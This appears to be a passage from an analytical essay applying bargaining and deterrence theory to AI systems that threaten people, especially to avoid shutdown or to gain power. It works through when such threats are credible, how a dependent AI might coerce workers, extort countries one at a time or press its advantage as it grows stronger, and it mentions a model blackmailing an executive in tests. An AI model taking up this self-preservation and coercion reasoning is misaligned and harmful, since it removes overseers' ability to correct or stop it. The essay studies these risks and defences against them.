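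The reverse case is an AI that can predict people well but that people can't read. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that this is the weaker position for the AI. The AI can see that people have bound themselves to refuse, but they can't see whether it has bound itself to punish them. They can therefore move to the right-hand column of the table and have the AI believe them. The paper concludes that there is no obvious winner even when both sides can read each other perfectly.

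The most dangerous AI would be one that had bound itself to carry out its threat but couldn't prove it. People would think it was bluffing and refuse its demand, and it would then carry out the threat.

### When a small demand is vital to the AI

The demand in all these examples was worth little to either side, but some demands that look trivial to people could matter enormously to an AI. Switching off a computer program or changing its settings is routine work, yet it could prevent an AI with a goal of its own from ever achieving that goal. Goldstein expects the off-switch and an AI's right to improve itself to be among the central disputes between AIs and people.

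The stakes are then no longer modest, but this alone does not make the threat believable. Suppose an AI would lose 1,000 units of value if people switched it off, and another 5 by carrying out its threat. If people refuse its demand and the threatened harm would only punish them, the AI has no reason to carry out the threat, because it would lose 1,005 instead of 1,000. If the harm had a 10% chance of preventing the shutdown, the AI's expected loss would be 905, so it would go ahead. With these numbers, any chance above 0.5% would be enough.

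An AI that could save itself by hurting people has a believable threat, as does an army that can take a valley. The threat is much weaker if the AI could only take revenge, like an air force that can only bomb cities. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on AI and rivalry between great powers, illustrates Schelling's related distinction between warnings and threats. A state that says it will defend its homeland is giving a warning, which needs no special credibility because anyone would expect it to fight, but if it threatens to start a nuclear war over an ally, its enemies may doubt it. By this test, an AI that says it will resist a shutdown is giving a warning.

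The approaching shutdown also weakens the usual deterrents against the AI, much as they weaken against a government about to fall. People can't deter the AI by threatening to switch it off when they are already doing so, and a good reputation is of little use to it if it will soon stop existing.

An AI that threatened force to avoid being switched off would have the further advantage of making a deterrent threat, since people could comply by doing nothing. Demanding the removal of existing limits would be harder, because the AI would have to compel people to act.

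However, such a demand is not small for people either. Goldstein argues that a bargain over an off-switch is unusually hard to reach because it is a bargain over power. Whichever side gives way is weaker in every later dispute, and people who gave up the switch would lose their best means of refusing the AI's next demand. A limited right to self-improvement would also shift some power to the AI.

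The possibility of further demands raises D, the loss from complying. People who expected to lose 1 by leaving an AI running might expect to lose 500 once they counted everything it could demand afterwards. If the threatened harm were 1,000, their critical risk, the probability of the threat being carried out above which they would do better to comply, would rise from 0.1% to 50%. They could then think the threat quite likely to be sincere and still have good reason to refuse.

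## Why an AI's excessive threat would still be doubted

An AI with no cities to lose and no voters to face would still have to convince the people it threatened that it could harm them, that it would do so if they refused, and that it would stop if they gave way. States often fail to convince their targets of these things, and some of the reasons would apply to any threatener.

### Needing the people it threatens

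People build, power and repair the computers that today's AI systems run on. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone would therefore destroy itself. Power stations need staff and spare parts. The chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, which relies on skills that engineers learn on the job and never write down.

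In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how long AI will depend on people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had died.

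The table compares an AI that still needs people with one that does not. Both threaten a harm of 1,000, such as a long breakdown of the power grid, over something that people would lose 1 by giving up. Both would lose 10 by backing down, because people would take their next threat less seriously. The dependent AI would lose 500 by carrying out the threat, because it needs the grid too. People don't know what either AI would lose by backing down, so q is their estimate of the chance that B is greater than C.

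| | Dependent AI | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people (H) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI's loss from carrying out the threat (C) | 500 | 5 |
| AI's loss from backing down (B) | 10 | 10 |
| What the AI would do after a refusal | Back down | Carry out the threat |
| People's estimate of the chance of execution (q) | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Expected harm (q × H) | 0.5 | 50 |
| People's loss from complying (D) | 1 | 1 |
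| People's best choice | Refuse | Comply |

Dependence restrains the first AI much as the fear of retaliation restrains a nuclear power, except that nobody has to retaliate.

But a dependent AI could threaten something it doesn't need. Suppose it threatens one city far from any chip factory, and if it carried out the threat, people would lose 100 and the AI 20. If people see a 2% chance that the AI would lose more than 20 by backing down, their expected harm from refusing is 2, so they should comply. Dependence therefore makes the largest threats hard to believe, but smaller ones can still be credible. Which ones are credible depends on where the people the AI needs live. Lee thinks they would be scattered widely because, for example, a mine in Chile needs someone on site to do what the machines can't.

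The AI could also spare the workers it needs and force them to serve it. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving people instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he doubts people would put up with it. Cotra worries that once AIs need only hundreds or thousands of people, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. AI Impacts replies that winning over everyone with the necessary skills would be much harder than winning over a chosen few.

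Some AIs might not care whether they survived. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power. This addresses the fear of a takeover better than the fear of a threat over something small. An AI that only wanted to finish one task this week might care little whether the grid was working next year.

The AI's dependence on people may also be temporary. Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty. People should get some warning, because an AI running its own chip factories is easier to notice than one lying about its goals. But Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are essential. That uncertainty would help the AI a great deal, because with the numbers in the table, people should refuse only if they are about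 99% sure that the AI still needs them.

### Showing the weapon without losing it

People must also believe that the AI can carry out its threat. The Sociable reports that, according to RAND researchers, an AI would need four things to threaten humanity with extinction: the aim of causing it, access to key physical systems, the ability to operate without human maintainers, and the ability to deceive people and avoid detection. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist argues that wiping out humanity would not be easy. Mass harm short of extinction would be easier, but people would still have reason to ask for proof that the AI could cause it.

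A state can test one bomb and keep the rest without showing anyone how to stop them, but many of the weapons an AI might use depend on secrecy. If it demonstrates a flaw in the software that runs power stations, engineers can fix the flaw. If it sends scientists a sample of a new virus, they can start work on a vaccine. If it reveals where it has hidden copies of itself, people can delete them.

An AI with many weapons could reveal one and still threaten to use the others. If it showed engineers ten serious flaws, they might reasonably suspect that it knew of more. It could also carry out part of the threat, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists among the ways to demonstrate commitment. That would prove it was able and willing to act, but it would also start the fight the threat was meant to avoid.

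Doubting that an AI can carry out its threat protects people less than one might expect. In the table, the self-sufficient AI's threat has an expected harm of 50 if everyone accepts that the AI can carry it out. If people think there is only a 10% chance that it can, the expected harm is still 5, and they should still comply. They should refuse only if they think the chance is below 2%.

Hoaxes could push the chance that a threat is real below 2%. Anyone can send a message claiming to be a rogue AI with a deadly virus. If 1,000 such messages arrived for every real one, the chance that a given threat was real would be about 0.1%, and the expected harm would be 0.05. People could then ignore all threats that came without proof. A real rogue AI would therefore have to offer proof, which might help people defend themselves.

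### Stopping at one demand

Even if people believed the threat, they would also have to believe the promise that goes with it. Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war to explain why an AI might find that promise especially hard to make credible.

In this model, two sides divide a pot worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war has not destroyed. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the pot. Each can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4. Because war destroys something, there is always a division that both sides prefer to fighting, provided that they agree about their chances and trust each other to keep the bargain.

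Goldstein thinks AIs and people would often disagree about their chances of winning a war. Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80% chance, and people think they have a 70% chance. The AI expects 0.64 from a war and people expect 0.56, so together they want 1.2, but the pot holds only 1.

People would have trouble estimating an AI's strength. A score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between AIs and people. AI systems also develop their strategies in training, so even their makers have limited insight into how they would pursue a goal. Some people might not accept that an AI could be an opponent, and would put their own chance of winning at 100%.

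Two sides that find a war's outcome equally hard to predict could still agree about the odds. Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree because AIs may analyse evidence differently. His view is plausible but uncertain, since today's language models learn largely from human writing and might judge a war much as people do.

Trust is a harder problem, because the AI's power may be growing. Suppose a pot worth 1 is at stake this year and another next year, and whoever wins a war this year gets both. People have an 80% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance next year. A war would still destroy 20% of whatever is at stake.

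People can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 from fighting now. If they keep the peace, they can get at most this year's whole pot, worth 1. Next year the AI could push them down to 0.16, which is all they could then expect from a war. Peace therefore gives them at most 1.16, so they do better to fight now even if the AI asks for nothing this year. A believable promise to leave them 0.3 next year would change their minds, but by then the AI would have little reason to keep it.

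The example assumes a sudden shift in power. Goldstein cites an argument by Fearon that rational opponents can often keep the peace when power shifts gradually. But AI abilities sometimes jump unexpectedly, and an AI that helped to design its successors might improve very quickly. If people expected this, they would care little about the size of the AI's first demand and more about what it could take later, especially if it asked for something that would make it stronger, such as more computing power.

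Before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's nuclear programme, he repeatedly sought assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him, as Cebul and colleagues recount. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government. People who gave up their ability to switch off an AI in return for a promise would take a similar risk.

However, Cebul and colleagues' survey about a dispute with China suggests that mistrust may not be enough to make people resist. The 1,028 respondents advised on a demand that the United States recognise China's claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers. Some read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. Greater Chinese power reduced respondents' trust in China's assurances, but it increased their belief in its threat by about twice as much, and overall they were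 less willing to resist.

Cebul and colleagues note that a threatener could lose more than it gains by growing stronger when the target already believes the threat, because extra power then adds little fear. Targets usually doubt an excessive threat to begin with, so an AI making one might gain more than it lost by growing stronger.

A record of restraint also helped China. Respondents who read that it had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam were about 13% less willing to resist. A new AI would have no such record, and threatening mass harm to back a small demand would make one harder to build.

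### Making everyone an enemy

Like a lone AI, many terrorist groups have no territory to lose and no allies to offend. Abrahms (2006) studied 28 groups that the American government had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. Together they achieved about three of their 42 policy goals, or 7%. Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers consistently failed, whatever their goals.

In ProSocial World (2023), Abrahms blames this on a mistake about motives. He argues that people rarely judge terrorists' goals by their demands. They infer the goals from the violence, and assume that anyone who uses extreme means has extreme goals. He tested this idea in an experiment on a national sample of adults, according to a paper summary reproduced in Schneier's *Cognitive Biases About Violence as a Negotiating Tactic* (2013). Abrahms found that escalating violence undermines coercion in a way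 that standard bargaining theory misses.

If people judged an AI in the same way, a threat to kill millions for a little computer time would convince them that it wanted something far worse. They might be right, and a system willing to kill millions for so little would be dangerous even if it wanted nothing more at the moment.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Terrorists can't usually threaten to destroy a country, and the groups had already killed people, whereas an AI might only have made a threat. All 28 groups had been active since 2001, so the list may leave out some that got what they wanted and stopped. Abrahms also excluded campaigns that sought only money or the release of prisoners, the aims closest to a modest demand. Other scholars reached a more worrying conclusion. Robert Pape linked six of eleven suicide-terrorism campaigns to significant policy changes, although Abrahms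 objects that ten of the eleven targeted the same three countries.

A threat against everyone gives everyone a reason to hunt for the AI, but the AI could threaten a single country instead. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a threatener can extort targets one at a time if they do not help each other. Rival governments might hope to benefit from the victim's troubles. They would unite against the AI only if they believed it would threaten them next.

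The AI would face hostility as soon as it made the threat, which is a strong reason not to make one over something small. But it would face that hostility whether or not it carried out the threat, so people couldn't assume it was bluffing just because making the threat was foolish.

An AI that wanted something modest, such as more computer time, would usually have better ways of getting it than making a threat. It could ask for it, pay for it, trick someone into providing it, or take it secretly. A threat would give up the secrecy that several of these methods need. An AI might still turn to threats if people had already discovered it and were closing off its other options.

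Smaller threats, such as the blackmail of one executive by models in Anthropic's tests, would also provoke less hostility. But a conflict stays limited only if both sides recognise the same limits. Goldstein notes that armies often stop at a coastline, or spare enemy civilians so that the enemy will spare theirs, and that a war with an AI may have no such limits.

Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Both get 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to choose it too. Without familiar limits, a quarrel that began with a small threat could therefore become a total war. His suggested remedies include publishing a list of penalties in advance, so that,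 for example, the AI would lose a particular group of computers if it attacked a particular city. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed something similar for nuclear weapons in 1955.

### Never giving in

People could commit to refusing any demand backed by a threat, so that an AI that knew this would not threaten them. The United States already has a reputation for strictly refusing to negotiate with groups that take its citizens hostage, according to Cebul and colleagues. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that potential victims could pledge to support each other and to punish anyone who makes threats.

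Whether a policy of refusal is wise depends on how many threats it prevents and how dangerous the remaining ones are. Suppose that over ten years, giving in would attract 20 threats and lose people 1 unit each time, or 20 in total, while refusing would attract only two threats. If both came from dependent AIs like the one in the earlier table, the expected harm from refusing would be 2 × 0.5 = 1, so refusing would be much better. If both came from self-sufficient AIs, the expected harm would be 2 × 50 = 100, and giving in would be better.

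Against self-sufficient AIs, the policy of refusal would therefore have to prevent about 98% of threats to be worthwhile. But demands would probably grow as a threatener learned it could get more. If the average demand rose to 10, people would lose 200 by giving in, and refusal would again be the better policy.

A government must also keep to its policy of refusal when it is first tested. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration, which publicly refused to bargain with terrorists, secretly sold weapons to Iran to try to free American hostages in Lebanon. An AI that knew this history might not believe a government's promise to refuse. The promise would also fail against an AI that had already bound itself to punish refusal.

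Each country would also prefer somebody else to take the risk. Everyone benefits when threats stop working, but only the country that refuses suffers if the threat turns out to be sincere. A government might therefore praise the policy but quietly give in when it is threatened itself.

A strict policy could also lead people to reject fair requests. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from trade by what the other party would have done by default. An AI that says it will stop working unless people change its conditions is proposing a trade, much like a union that calls a strike, while one that threatens to poison a reservoir over the same demand is extorting them. But if the AI already runs the reservoir's pumps, stopping work could do similar harm, and the distinction is harder to make.

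Refusal is safest when people have prepared for it. They can find and fix weaknesses in advance, keep the power grid able to run without AI, and make sure that no single official can hand over what an AI is likely to want. These measures lower H or make compliance harder, so they help even if the AI does not believe the promise. If people have not prepared, giving in to a harmless demand may give them time to find the AI and shut it down, but delay is a mistake if the AI is growing stronger faster than they are closing in on it.

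### When threats become unnecessary

Goldstein's analysis leaves out AIs far stronger than people. In the bargaining model, suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of the pot. The AI can expect about 0.98 from fighting, and people can expect about 0.01. Peace would save only the 0.01 that war would destroy, so there is almost nothing to bargain over. An AI that strong could take a small thing without needing to threaten people.

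People's doubts would not protect them then, because the AI would not need to be believed. Between rough equality and overwhelming superiority, an AI could spend a long period able to take some things but having to bargain for others. That period could be short if AIs improved themselves quickly.

An AI could also become stronger than people before it stopped needing them. Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could control the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Like Schelling's policeman, who needs his prisoner to walk, such an AI would have a use for threats because it would need people to do things for it. But a threat to kill everyone would be one of its least believable, because carrying it out would also kill its workers.
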